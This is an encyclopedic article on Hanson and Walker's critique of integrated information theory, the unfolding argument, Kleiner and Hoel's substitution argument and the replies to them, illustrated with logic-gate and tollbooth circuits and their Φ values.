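# Jake Hanson's critique of integrated information theory, the unfolding argument and the replies

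## Integrated information theory and the unfolding argument

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system, so a system is conscious because of how its parts act on one another, regardless of its outward behavior. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers argued that a theory of this kind is either already false or impossible to test. Jake Hanson, with Sara Walker at Arizona State University, was first author of the papers that used concrete circuits to make the argument. The dispute began slightly earlier, when a mostly Lausanne-based group published the "unfolding argument".

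Tononi's group starts from experience itself, whereas most research on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for activity that accompanies reports of experience. They list properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience, call these axioms, and translate each into a requirement on the physical system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) states that experience exists and that it is intrinsic, specific, unified, definite and structured. The dispute centres on unity. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) illustrate unity in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that set out IIT 3.0, with the word SONO in the middle of a blank page. Seeing the word is one experience, which does not reduce to seeing SO on one half-page plus seeing NO on another.

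Integrated information theory tests for the physical counterpart of unity by cutting the connections between a system's parts. Hanson (2021), in *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, describes the test as stopping the parts from exchanging information and checking whether the system's dynamics change. If they do not, the parts were acting independently. Φ (phi) measures the change under the cut that makes the least difference. The cuts run one way, so a cut can replace the signals from A to B with noise and leave those from B to A alone. Albantakis and colleagues reason that a part does not belong to the system if it cannot affect the rest or the rest cannot affect it.

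In a chain where A drives B and B drives C, no influence runs backwards from C towards A. Cutting all backward influence therefore leaves the dynamics unchanged, so Φ = 0. The same holds for a feed-forward system of any size, meaning one whose parts influence one another in only one direction. In IIT 3.0 a system is conscious only if Φ is above zero, so no feed-forward system is conscious. IIT 4.0 has two measures, φ_s for how irreducible a system is and Φ for the summed integrated information of its whole cause-effect structure. Feed-forward systems are also not conscious under IIT 4.0, because φ_s is zero unless every part can influence every other, at least indirectly.

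Nobody can observe another system's experience directly, so a test of IIT has to compare what Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, call a prediction and an inference. The prediction is what the theory implies about a system's experience, given data on its internal workings. The inference is what an experimenter concludes about that experience from reports or behaviour. If a theory implies, on the basis of brain data, that someone is seeing a cat, but the person reports seeing a dog, the mismatch counts against the theory. In IIT the prediction depends on wiring, while the inference normally depends on behaviour. The unfolding argument rests on the fact that wiring can change while behaviour stays the same.

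### Four premises and a dilemma

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) aim their argument at causal structure theories, their term for theories that make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact, independently of its input-output behaviour. Besides IIT, their example is recurrent processing theory. Victor Lamme proposed in this theory that seeing becomes conscious when signals from higher visual areas feed back to neurons that the first sweep of activity has already reached. The evidence comes from experiments in which early visual cortex shows this feedback activity when people see a figure, but not when a mask hides the figure or the subject is under anaesthesia.

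The argument has four premises:

- P1: Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these go back to subjective reports.
- P2: For any recurrent system (one with feedback) there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
- P3: No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
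- P4: Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because how the brain gives rise to consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

The last premise, which later critics dispute, rules out the exception in P3, because an experimenter who counts feedback in the brain as a sign of consciousness has assumed what the experiment is meant to test.

Doerig and colleagues argue that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. Such a theory is false if its defenders accept that the feed-forward twin of a conscious system may be conscious too, and outside science if they insist that the twin is unconscious although no experiment can tell the two apart. To illustrate the second option, Doerig and colleagues describe two small robots that behave identically, one with Φ above zero and one with Φ = 0. Every experiment on consciousness gives the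 same result for both, so the only reason to hold that just one of them is conscious is a prior belief in IIT, which makes the defence circular. A believer in recurrent processing theory, or in a rival formula for Φ, could defend a different verdict in the same way, and each theory would end up with its own kind of "consciousness".

Tononi's group had already published an answer of sorts. Oizumi and colleagues accept behaviour and reports as a reliable guide to consciousness in ordinary cases, typically awake adults, and think researchers can use them to validate a theory. Researchers can then apply the theory where behaviour is a poor guide, as with brain-damaged patients, unfamiliar animals and machines. This approach is common in science, but it works only if the human data can favour IIT over theories that disagree with it about the robots, and Doerig and colleagues deny that they can.

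### Why the twins exist

The second premise is the least controversial, although it sounds like the bold one. Doerig and colleagues treat any behavioural experiment as an input-output function. In a masking study, for example, a screen flashes an arrow and then a second shape that can make the arrow invisible. The stimuli are the inputs, and the button presses or spoken reports are the outputs. Electrodes in the brain and magnetic pulses through the skull add further inputs. Recurrent and feed-forward neural networks are both universal approximators, which means that for any input-output function, some network of each kind reproduces it as accurately as one likes. So whatever a recurrent network does in an experiment, some feed-forward network does too. Doerig and colleagues call replacing the recurrent network with the feed-forward one "unfolding".

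Oizumi and colleagues had themselves built a recurrent network and a feed-forward equivalent five years earlier. Feedback allows a network to use its own past states. A feed-forward network can get the same information by passing each element's state down a chain of extra nodes, one for each past time step, and combining the chains further along. In their example, the recurrent network has a Φ of 0.76 in the state they depict. Its feed-forward counterpart needs many more elements and has Φ = 0, but gives the same outputs over at least four time steps, which covers 9⁴ = 6,561 input combinations. They called it a "zombie" and presented it as a result of the theory. Both sides therefore accept the mathematics but disagree about how to interpret it.

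The approximation theorems guarantee a match as close as one likes, but not quite the identity that P3 mentions. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, restrict the equivalence to computations that stay within some maximal number of time steps. Neither point weakens the argument much, since experiments end and instruments have limited precision. For machines with finitely many states, Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, invoke a theorem from automata theory that gives an exact match, provided that a component may still read its own last state. They also describe feedback as necessary but not sufficient for a positive Φ, whereas Doerig and colleagues write that Φ is always above zero in recurrent systems. This slip by Doerig and colleagues does not affect the argument, which requires only a recurrent system with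 positive Φ and a feed-forward twin.

A real-life illustration in the same paper is less convincing. Feed-forward networks learned to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and a later team matched this with recurrent networks. But two programs can get similar scores without making the same move in the same situation, and the premise is about systems with the same function.

### High Φ with the same behaviour

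Unfolding removes Φ and keeps behaviour fixed. The appendices of Doerig and colleagues go in the opposite direction and add as much Φ as one wants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown in 2014, and Tononi had agreed, that certain systems, some of them plain grids of logic gates, can reach arbitrarily high Φ. Take a feed-forward network that computes a function F in two stages, first f_α and then f_β. Between the stages, insert one of these high-Φ devices, which applies some function g to whatever passes through it. Directly after it, place a feed-forward network that computes the inverse, g⁻¹, and so undoes the effect. Reading from right to left, the whole now computes

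f_β ∘ g⁻¹ ∘ g ∘ f_α = F,

which is the function it computed before. The trick requires that g never send two different inputs to the same output, since otherwise no inverse exists; Aaronson's construction from Vandermonde matrices, which are invertible, meets the condition. The feed-forward parts contribute nothing to Φ, so the network as a whole has exactly the Φ of the inserted device.

An echo state network is another way to do this. Inputs drive a fixed recurrent network, called the "reservoir", and a feed-forward read-out learns to extract the desired output from the reservoir's activity. If the reservoir is a large and rich enough high-Φ device, the echo state network can in principle learn any function.

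Φ is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for any given behaviour. A network with Φ = 0 could behave exactly like a waking person, and one with enormous Φ could behave like a sleeping person. The experience that IIT assigns to a system can also differ from the one the system reports. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, say a cat and a house, and the viewer sees one at a time. Doerig and colleagues imagine a feed-forward network that performs this task, then add a recurrent network whose structure, according to IIT, amounts to the smell of ham. A second network cancels the effect, as before. The system reports seeing a cat, but IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

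A defender of IIT would object to the wording. According to IIT, the conscious entity is the maximally irreducible set of parts, which cannot include the feed-forward surroundings. So the inserted device smells ham, and the machinery that produces the report about the cat experiences nothing. This correction is fair, but it does not help with testing the theory. If the part that has the experience can differ from the part that reports it, a report is evidence about the experience only if one already knows the wiring and trusts the theory.

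### The hearing implant

The same problem can arise within one person. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces a person's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same patterns of nerve impulses as the old tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before. The person still says they enjoy the sound of rain, still follows conversation, and gives the same answers in every hearing experiment. A causal structure theorist must either grant that the person still hears, in which case causal structure was not what mattered, or claim that hearing has changed or gone, which no observation supports.

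The example assumes that the sound-processing areas can be isolated from the rest of the brain, which may not be possible, according to a footnote in the paper. The fallback is to unfold the whole brain. The resulting "feed-forward brain" would describe seeing red, fall asleep and wake up, and pass the Turing test, all without consciousness according to IIT. The implant is arguably still the harder case for a defender of IIT. If IIT is right, a fully unfolded brain has no conscious subject who could be mistaken. The implant patient has a largely intact recurrent brain and is presumably conscious, yet may be sincerely and undetectably wrong about whether they can hear.

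The unfolding argument resembles the zombie argument, which David Chalmers made well known. A zombie is indistinguishable from a conscious person from the outside, and shouts "ouch" when it touches a hot stove, but feels nothing. If such beings are possible, physical and functional accounts of consciousness leave something out. Doerig and colleagues argue that the two arguments differ in two ways. First, theirs applies only to causal structure theories and, if anything, favours functional ones, because unfolding changes a network's wiring but keeps its function. Second, one can reject the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, as Daniel Dennett does, whereas the existence of unfolded networks is a mathematical fact. One might add that the claim that the feed-forward twin is unconscious comes from IIT and is not an assumption of the unfolding argument.

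### What the argument leaves standing

Functional theories such as global workspace theory are supposed to escape the unfolding argument. In global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The theory's proponents usually describe the workspace as a densely recurrent network, but Doerig and colleagues sketch a feed-forward version in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other processes can read them at any layer. The feed-forward network still broadcasts, so under the theory it does not differ in consciousness from the recurrent one. Doerig and colleagues add that if workspace theorists took recurrence itself to be essential, they would have a causal structure theory and would face the same dilemma.

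The sketch shows that a feed-forward network can contain a workspace, but not that every network with the same outward behaviour contains one. A network that behaved the same way without a workspace would raise the original problem again. Kleiner and Hoel later generalised the problem to theories well beyond IIT.

Doerig and colleagues also concede that waking human brains are likely to have high Φ, because integrating information efficiently is useful. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, and feed-forward networks generally need many more neurons than recurrent ones to do the same job (image recognition is an exception). Φ may therefore be a good marker of consciousness in humans without being identical with it.

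This concession covers the best-known evidence for IIT. Experimenters send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how far the electrical response spreads and how varied its pattern is. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and clinicians have used the method to assess brain-injured patients. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, judge that the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too. They add that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, only proxies for it. Following a recent proposal, they distinguish a "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere, from a "weak" IIT, which looks for explanatory correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings.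 The unfolding argument challenges the strong version but has little force against a weak version that makes no claims about feed-forward robots.

The difference in size still gives defenders of the strong version a possible reply. Oizumi and colleagues had argued that evolution should favour integrated systems because they need fewer units and connections, work faster and learn more flexibly. If the feed-forward twin is always larger, then the two systems differ in size as well as wiring, and Φ might track a real advantage that doesn't show up when comparing inputs and outputs. Hanson and Walker tried to rule this out by using pairs of circuits of the same size.

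## Hanson and Walker's circuits with the same states and different Φ

In 2019, Hanson and Walker tried to rule out efficiency as an explanation by looking for pairs of circuits that have the same number of parts and go through matching sequences of internal states, but differ in Φ. Neither behaviour nor size can explain why, according to IIT, one circuit in such a pair is conscious and the other is not.

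Hanson and Walker start from the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which concerns finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and input. According to the theorem, any such machine can be reproduced by a chain of simple components in which each component reads only the input, its own last state and the states of earlier components. No signal runs back up the chain, so Φ = 0. However, the chain may need many more components than the original machine, and several states of the chain may correspond to a single state of the original.

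A feed-forward version of the same size has to meet a stricter condition. Suppose a machine has 2ⁿ states, which n bits are just enough to label. Hanson and Walker divide the states into two equal blocks so that all the states in a block move to the same block at the next step. Bit 1 records the block. Its next value depends only on its present value, because the current block determines the next one. They then split each block in half by the same rule, and bit 2 records the half. Its next value depends only on bits 1 and 2. After n rounds every state has its own label, and no bit depends on a later one. If no such sequence of even splits exists, the machine has no feed-forward version with n bits.

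### Two gates

Their smallest example has an AND gate and an OR gate. The AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and the OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Each gate takes its own last output and the other gate's as inputs, so there is feedback between them. The feed-forward version replaces the AND gate with a COPY gate, which repeats its own last output. The OR gate still takes both gates' last outputs as inputs. In the table, the first digit is the state of the AND or COPY gate and the second is the state of the OR gate.

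| Current state | Next state, AND/OR | Next state, COPY/OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Swapping the labels 01 and 11 throughout the AND/OR column turns it into the COPY/OR column. The swap comes from the block method. In the AND/OR circuit, 00 and 11 form one block and 01 and 10 form the other, and the circuit never moves between them. A bit that records the block therefore never changes, so it is a COPY gate.

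Both circuits have three states that they never leave and a fourth that leads to one of those three. Yet Φ is above zero in every state that the AND/OR circuit can reach, and it is always zero for the COPY/OR circuit. Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on how a circuit encodes its states rather than on the computation it performs.

Hanson and Walker repeat the exercise with three gates. Two output 1 when their inputs agree, and the third outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The original circuit has feedback and a positive Φ wherever Φ is defined. In the relabelled version, one bit flips at every step, a second keeps its value, and the third copies the second. The flipping bit has no connection to the other two, so the relabelled version is two separate devices.

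### A tollbooth that counts to eight

The 2019 circuits have no input except the passage of time. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020; revised and published in a journal in 2021), Hanson and Walker designed two circuits to control a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The tollbooth needs eight memory states, and each coin moves it to the next one. Each circuit has three flip-flops, standard electronic components that store one bit each. The barrier lifts when the circuit returns to 000, so the same motor works with either circuit.

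| Coins counted | Feedback booth | Feed-forward booth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or 8) | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

For the feedback booth, they assigned the labels at random. As a result, the next value of each bit depends on both of the others. For example, bit 2 changes from 0 to 1 only when bits 1 and 3 are equal, and bit 3 changes from 0 to 1 only when bit 1 is 0 and bit 2 is 1. PyPhi, the standard software for computing Φ, gives a value above zero for all eight states.

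The feed-forward booth counts in ordinary binary, with the ones digit on the left. Bit 1 flips with every coin, bit 2 flips when bit 1 is 1, and bit 3 flips when bits 1 and 2 are both 1. The blocks are easy to recognise because bit 1 shows whether the count is even or odd, and bits 1 and 2 together give the remainder after division by four. No bit depends on a later one, so Φ = 0 in every state.

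The "conscious" feedback booth is no more efficient than the feed-forward one. Both use three bits, but the feed-forward booth needs only one AND gate besides its flip-flops, while the feedback booth needs several gates.

### Where same-size twins run out

One counterexample refutes the claim that a positive Φ always makes a system more economical, but it doesn't show that a brain has a feed-forward equivalent of the same size. Hanson and Walker say that the method requires a high degree of symmetry in the transitions between states, and that they know of no way to tell in advance whether a given computation qualifies. They also concede that sufficiently complex computations with eight states cannot run on three bits without feedback, which then has what they call "indispensable functional consequences".

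The construction also depends on eight being a power of two. Each bit added to a feed-forward chain either leaves the length of its repeating cycle unchanged or doubles it, so a chain of bits that advances with each coin can only repeat after 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two coins. No number of bits would work for a booth that charged six coins. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem still covers that booth, but only by allowing a component with three states. A defender of IIT could ask what that component is made of, because a version built from bits would contain feedback. In an experiment of limited length, chains of delay nodes like those of Oizumi and colleagues can reproduce the booth's behaviour without such a component, though the circuit has to be larger.

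The efficiency reply therefore fails for some small machines but could still apply to brains. It may explain why evolution produced brains with high Φ, but it gives no reason to think that a bulkier brain with the same behaviour would feel nothing.

### Two levels of description

Hanson and Walker use the tollbooths to locate the disagreement about testing, with two terms borrowed from Chalmers. A finite-state description lists a machine's abstract states and the transitions between them, such as "three coins" followed by "four coins". A combinatorial-state description writes each state as the joint state of the machine's parts, which fixes how the parts depend on one another. The two booths have the same finite-state description but different combinatorial-state descriptions. Engineers can still choose which gates to use, such as AND, OR and NOT gates or only NAND gates, without changing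 Φ.

IIT thus makes its predictions from the combinatorial-state description, and they differ between the booths. Whether this counts against the theory depends on how an experimenter infers experience:

- If the inference uses the finite-state description, or anything more abstract such as behaviour, it must be the same for both booths. At least one prediction is then wrong, and IIT is falsified.
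- If the inference uses the combinatorial-state description, the only difference it can draw on is the encoding, from which Φ is itself calculated. Prediction and inference can then never conflict, and IIT is unfalsifiable.

According to Hanson and Walker, proponents of IIT rely in the laboratory on sleep and verbal reports, which have no natural binary encoding, but switch to internal wiring when they defend the existence of feed-forward zombies.

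The preprint called IIT "metaphysical" if its defenders reject the usual inferences. The journal version is more cautious. There, Hanson and Walker say that every method of inferring experience depends on theory. Judging by behaviour, for example, already assumes that "consciousness is as consciousness does", so a theory can be falsified only relative to a chosen method of inference. They also grant that an unfalsifiable theory may still be scientific if its connections to other ideas let observations bear on its axioms. They doubt that IIT meets this condition, because whether Φ is present makes no observable difference beyond the internal encoding.

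Hanson and Walker propose a requirement of invariance, under which a theory's prediction must not change if a change to the system leaves everything used to infer its experience the same. Φ violates this requirement when experience is inferred from behaviour. Their example of a quantity that does better is group complexity, a measure from automata theory that depends on the finite-state description and not on the encoding. They describe it as the number of resets in a Krohn-Rhodes decomposition. Mathematicians usually define it as the smallest number of layers of reversible components that the decomposition needs, and on that definition both tollbooths have a group complexity of 1. The measure could also be falsified, for example if it rose in a model of someone falling asleep. Hanson and Walker do not propose it as a serious theory of consciousness, since a single number seems much too simple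 to capture what an experience is like.

It may not even escape the original problem. Hanson and Walker write that fixed input-output behaviour implies a fixed finite-state description, but only the converse is true, since machines with different internal states can behave identically. Hanson corrects this in the dissertation and extends the argument to machine-state functionalism, the view that conscious states correspond to the abstract states of a machine. One example is a machine that counts to four or to eight, depending on its input. Its behaviour varies while its table of states and transitions stays the same, so a measure computed from the table alone, such as group complexity, cannot change with the behaviour. This example is less effective against IIT because Φ also takes the current state into account. Hanson concludes that predictions must stay the same whenever input-output behaviour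 does, and credits Alan Turing with reaching this conclusion in 1950. This requirement is much stronger than invariance under a change of labels, and it rules out many functional theories along with IIT.

### "Being is not doing"

In the 2023 paper on IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues in Tononi's group respond with three tollbooth circuits of their own, each of which counts eight coins. Each circuit has three binary units, and the circuits share an input-output function and a finite-state description. They examine each circuit after one coin, when its units are in the state 100.

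| Circuit | φ_s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, richer structure | 2 | One conscious system, Φ = 21.01 |
| Feedback, sparser structure | 2 | One conscious system, Φ = 3.64 |
| One unit drives the other two, with no signals back | 0 | Splits into three tiny systems, each with low Φ |

Albantakis and colleagues accept the equivalence that Hanson and Walker demonstrated, and add that two circuits with feedback and the same φ_s can do the same job yet differ almost sixfold in Φ. In IIT 4.0, each unit of the reducible circuit counts as a minimal conscious entity, so the circuit is not simply a zombie. Under the heading "Being is not doing", they argue that none of this is a problem, because experience depends on what a system is intrinsically and not on what it does for an observer. They apply the same reasoning to digital computers, which they think could in principle match any human function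 without experiencing anything like what humans do.

They also deny that the difference is hidden. The circuits go through equivalent sequences of states, but their units interact differently, and an experimenter can detect this by manipulating the units and observing the results. This is true of Hanson and Walker's own booths. Suppose a fault holds bit 1 at 0. The feed-forward booth then never leaves 000 and lifts its barrier for every coin. The feedback booth goes from 000 to 010 to 001 and back to 000, so it lifts its barrier for every third coin. The booths behave identically only while they are intact. Calling the difference between them a permutation of labels understates it, because the bits are physical components and turning one booth into the other requires rewiring.

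This reply shows that the circuits differ physically in ways an experimenter can detect, but not that the difference has anything to do with experience. Hanson and Walker need not dispute the physical difference, since they built the circuits with different wiring. Two circuits with Φ = 0 and different encodings can also respond differently to a stuck bit, and no one infers from this that one of them is conscious. Inferring experience from the wiring requires accepting IIT's axioms and their translation into physical requirements. Albantakis and colleagues accept both, and regard the theory as testable through its predictions about human brains. Hanson does not appear to have replied publicly to their analysis.

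### More than one value of Φ

A separate criticism is that IIT 3.0 does not always define a unique Φ. Computing Φ requires finding, for each group of parts, the set of elements on which it has its most irreducible cause and the set on which it has its most irreducible effect. Several sets often tie, the definition does not say which to choose, and the choice can change Φ. For the AND/OR circuit, Hanson finds 83 values that fit the definition equally well, and PyPhi reports only one of them. Published results have the same problem, including the Φ of a three-part model of the fission yeast cell cycle. Hanson tests four proposed remedies. Two of them, always choosing the smallest set and always choosing the largest, do not guarantee a unique value. The other two give Φ = 0 for the AND/OR circuit, which Hanson considers clearly integrated. Under either of these last two rules, the two-gate pair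 would no longer differ in Φ, but the general argument could still be made with other circuits.

The ambiguity matters because IIT identifies Φ with the amount of consciousness, which ought to be a definite quantity. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that this identity is plausible only if no other formula fits the axioms and Φ is never ill-defined. They present three ways in which Φ falls short of this standard. Albantakis and colleagues (2023) include a procedure for resolving ties, but they list the treatment of ties in symmetric systems among the choices still open to further evaluation.

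## Kleiner and Hoel's generalisation and the replies to the argument

Hanson and Walker's circuits are a problem for IIT because the theory predicts experience from wiring, while experimenters infer it from behaviour. Most other theories of consciousness also base their predictions on what happens inside the brain. In 2021 Johannes Kleiner, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, and Erik Hoel, of Tufts University, argued that nearly all of these theories face the same problem because of the way researchers test them.

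Kleiner and Hoel begin with a physical system, such as a brain in a particular state. Measuring it produces a dataset, o, made up of prediction data and inference data. The prediction data describe the system's internal workings and might come from a brain scanner. The inference data are reports or other behaviour. The theory assigns the dataset a set of possible experiences, pred(o), since noisy data may not identify a single one. The experimenter infers a single experience, inf(o). The dataset falsifies the theory if inf(o) ∉ pred(o), for example if the theory allows red or orange and the person reports green.

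A substitution replaces a system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Suppose both systems report red, but the theory predicts red for the first and green for the second. The experimenter infers red for both, because the inference depends only on the report, so at least one prediction must conflict with the inference. Unfolding a recurrent network and replacing one tollbooth circuit with the other are both substitutions.

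One such conflict might not matter much, since the theory could be right about an odd system and the experimenter wrong. Kleiner and Hoel therefore look for a substitution for every possible report. They need two assumptions:

- The theory is minimally informative: for any dataset, there is another for which it makes an incompatible prediction.
- Prediction and inference data are independent: given any two sets of internal data and any report, there are two possible systems that both give the report, one with each set of internal data.

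The theory makes incompatible predictions for at least two sets of internal data. By independence, two systems with those internals can both give any given report, so every report has a substitution. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Nobody has to build the falsifying system, as long as it is physically possible.

Kleiner and Hoel think that ordinary experiments already rely on independence, even though it sounds like a strong assumption. In an artificial neural network, the report is usually the last layer, and one can add or rewire hidden nodes without changing that layer's output. A fast enough Turing machine could, in principle, reproduce a person's answers with completely different internals. An appendix weakens the assumption to cover only pairs of internal data whose predictions are incompatible but otherwise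 as similar as possible.

The proof shows that, for each report, the theory's prediction and the experimenter's inference disagree about at least one system. This is weaker than the conclusion that every inference is wrong. A defender of IIT can say that "I see red" is good evidence when a human says it and poor evidence when an unfolded robot does. Each kind of report would then be misleading when some systems give it, but reports from humans may still be reliable. Much of the later dispute is about whether this answer is legitimate.

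### Theories that cannot fail

A theorist could avoid substitutions by tying the prediction to the report, as behaviourism does by equating consciousness with behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel call the two kinds of data strictly dependent if a function f gives the prediction data o_i from the inference data o_r in every conceivable dataset, so that o_i = f(o_r). Anyone who knows which reports an experiment could produce can then work out every pairing of report and prediction in advance. If any pairing is a mismatch, the theory is already false; otherwise, no experimental result could count against it.

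Global workspace theory can fall on either side, depending on how it is stated. If it predicts experience from a burst of activity across long-range connections in the brain, its predictions come from internal data and substitutions threaten it. If the claim is that a person is conscious of whatever is available for report, the theory's predictions can never disagree with the person's reports. Doerig and colleagues had presented the theory as escaping their argument.

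Kleiner and Hoel see two ways out. Prediction and inference could depend on each other without one determining the other, which they call "lenient dependency", though they know of no theory or method of testing that achieves this. Or theorists could deny that physics is causally closed and propose that experience itself changes what a physical system does. Experimenters could test such a theory by looking for the change directly, but most neuroscientists don't want to make that claim about physics.

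Kleiner and Hoel also consider whether the argument would rule out ordinary science, such as accepted theories that relate temperature to the motion of molecules. They answer that a thermometer gives access to temperature separately from measurements of the molecules, whereas in consciousness research the physical system determines both the brain data and the report. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, makes the fair objection that a thermometer reading depends on the molecules too. A better contrast might be that physicists have good reason to trust thermometers across many different gases, while researchers disagree about whether reports track experience in every kind of system.

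Ganesh's main objection is that changing a system's internals need not change a theory's prediction. Two recurrent networks can have different numbers of hidden units and still go through equivalent functional states. A theory that uses only the finite-state description makes the same prediction for both, so swapping them does not count against it. Ganesh concludes that functional theories of this kind have no substitutions. Ganesh also calls the theorem incomplete, because its definition of independence ignores changes to the internal data that don't change the prediction. But the definition requires that any internal data can accompany any report, including data for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction, so the theorem holds as stated.

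Ganesh's proof that functional theories have no substitutions has a gap, because it assumes that systems with the same inputs and outputs always share a functional structure. Hanson later corrected this assumption in the work with Walker. Substitutions are possible if a functional theory depends on internal states that behaviour does not fix, and a theory that depends only on what behaviour fixes is close to strict dependence. Ganesh replies that any single output reveals only part of a functional state. But the proof holds behaviour fixed across all inputs, which determines the states completely if the theory depends only on what behaviour fixes.

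### Brain measures and circularity

In *Brain states matter* (2020), a separate reply to the unfolding argument, Kleiner proved that the argument's premises create the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness. Kleiner took this as a reason to look for a faulty premise and chose P4, which rules out assuming in advance that brain activity is a sign of consciousness. Without P4 the argument fails, because two systems that behave alike can still differ in brain activity.

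In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) follow Kleiner in denying that using brain measures is circular. They describe an experiment to test a theory that humans need recurrent processing in a certain brain area to have a certain experience. Researchers would briefly disrupt the processing with magnetic pulses, then ask volunteers, or themselves, whether the experience changed. The researchers could interpret the answer without assuming the theory.

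The experiment avoids circularity, but it is a weak counterexample to P4 because reports still decide the result. A pulse that disrupts feedback also disrupts whatever the area does, so a functional theory would predict the same change in experience. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to replace the area with a feed-forward circuit that does the same job, as in the imaginary hearing implant, and then the reports would stay the same by design. Usher and colleagues anticipate the demand for such a replacement and answer that their experiment still tests whether recurrence is necessary in humans, even if it cannot settle the question for robots. The experiment could show that human consciousness fails when recurrence does, but not whether recurrence matters apart from the function it supports.

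Kleiner's objection is stronger in clinical cases. In the doctoral thesis *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, Ellia argues that the unfolding argument commits its proponents to a radical functionalism that doesn't work for assessing patients. Some patients may be conscious but unable to show it because an injury has damaged the pathways from experience to speech and movement. Doctors then have little evidence except what they can measure in the brain. Proponents of the argument can accept a brain-based measure of consciousness if researchers first checked it on people who could report their experiences, but they reject using it to declare a perfectly articulate robot unconscious.

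### First-person experience as evidence

The earliest published reply, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun's *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), concentrates on what counts as data. According to *A response to the unfolding argument*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about a draft of the reply, Tsuchiya and colleagues accuse Doerig and colleagues of methodological behaviourism, the doctrine that psychologists should study only outward behaviour. They would start from the link between experience and report that each person knows at first hand, then study how the reports relate to mechanisms in the brain. They think this lets researchers distinguish two systems with the same input-output function by understanding how each works inside.

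The blogger objects that this method still relies on reports. If two systems give the same reports despite their different wiring, the method offers no separate evidence that one of them is a zombie. The blogger is more persuaded by another of their points, that many scientific theories make some predictions nobody can test, and scientists judge them by their other predictions. Niccolò Negro, who later co-wrote with Usher, also argued in 2020 that a theory can legitimately start from experience, and that falsifiability is a poor criterion for what counts as science.

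Both sides discuss no-report experiments. Researchers first find a bodily sign that accompanies reports of a given experience, such as an involuntary eye movement called optokinetic nystagmus. They then use this sign to infer what people experience without asking them. This helps to separate the brain activity behind an experience from the activity involved in reporting it.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that such experiments still depend on a public measurement. They do not dismiss first-person experience, but hold that it enters science only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two. Usher and colleagues answer with a simpler case, in which an awake, attentive person looks at a clear, unmasked image. A researcher can conclude, without measuring anything,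 that the person sees the image, because the researcher has a similar brain and would see it in the same situation.

This is a real use of first-person evidence, and Herzog and colleagues' account leaves little room for it. But it doesn't help much in choosing between theories, since they all agree that the person sees the image. It also depends on the speaker being similar to humans. Usher and colleagues trust a report only if they have no reason to suspect a lie, the route from experience to report is intact, and the speaker resembles humans in relevant ways, including brain structure. An unfolded robot fails the last condition. Usher and colleagues add that the cerebellum, whose processing is largely feed-forward, seems to play no particular part in human consciousness. But the cerebellum also has a different function from the visual cortex, so a functional theorist could explain this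 too.

Herzog and colleagues also argue that relying on first-person experience undermines IIT. They imagine a robot that performs complex tasks and talks about them but, according to the theory, only ever smells coffee. If the theory allows this, all of us might be smelling coffee all the time and be unable to say so. They call the position "dissociative epiphenomenalism", because on this view experience has no effect on anything measurable, including reports. Yet researchers arrived at IIT's axioms by reflecting on experience and reporting what they found. Herzog and colleagues argue that if the theory is true, neither those reports nor the axioms can be trusted.

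Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, extends this from reports to beliefs. He imagines a machine that, at random, either unfolds your brain or leaves it alone. Either way, you come out convinced that you are conscious, but according to IIT you are conscious only if the machine left your brain alone. So you cannot be certain that you are conscious until someone has looked at your brain, which contradicts IIT's starting point that one's experience exists beyond doubt. Michel notes that Murray Shanahan had made a very similar argument before.

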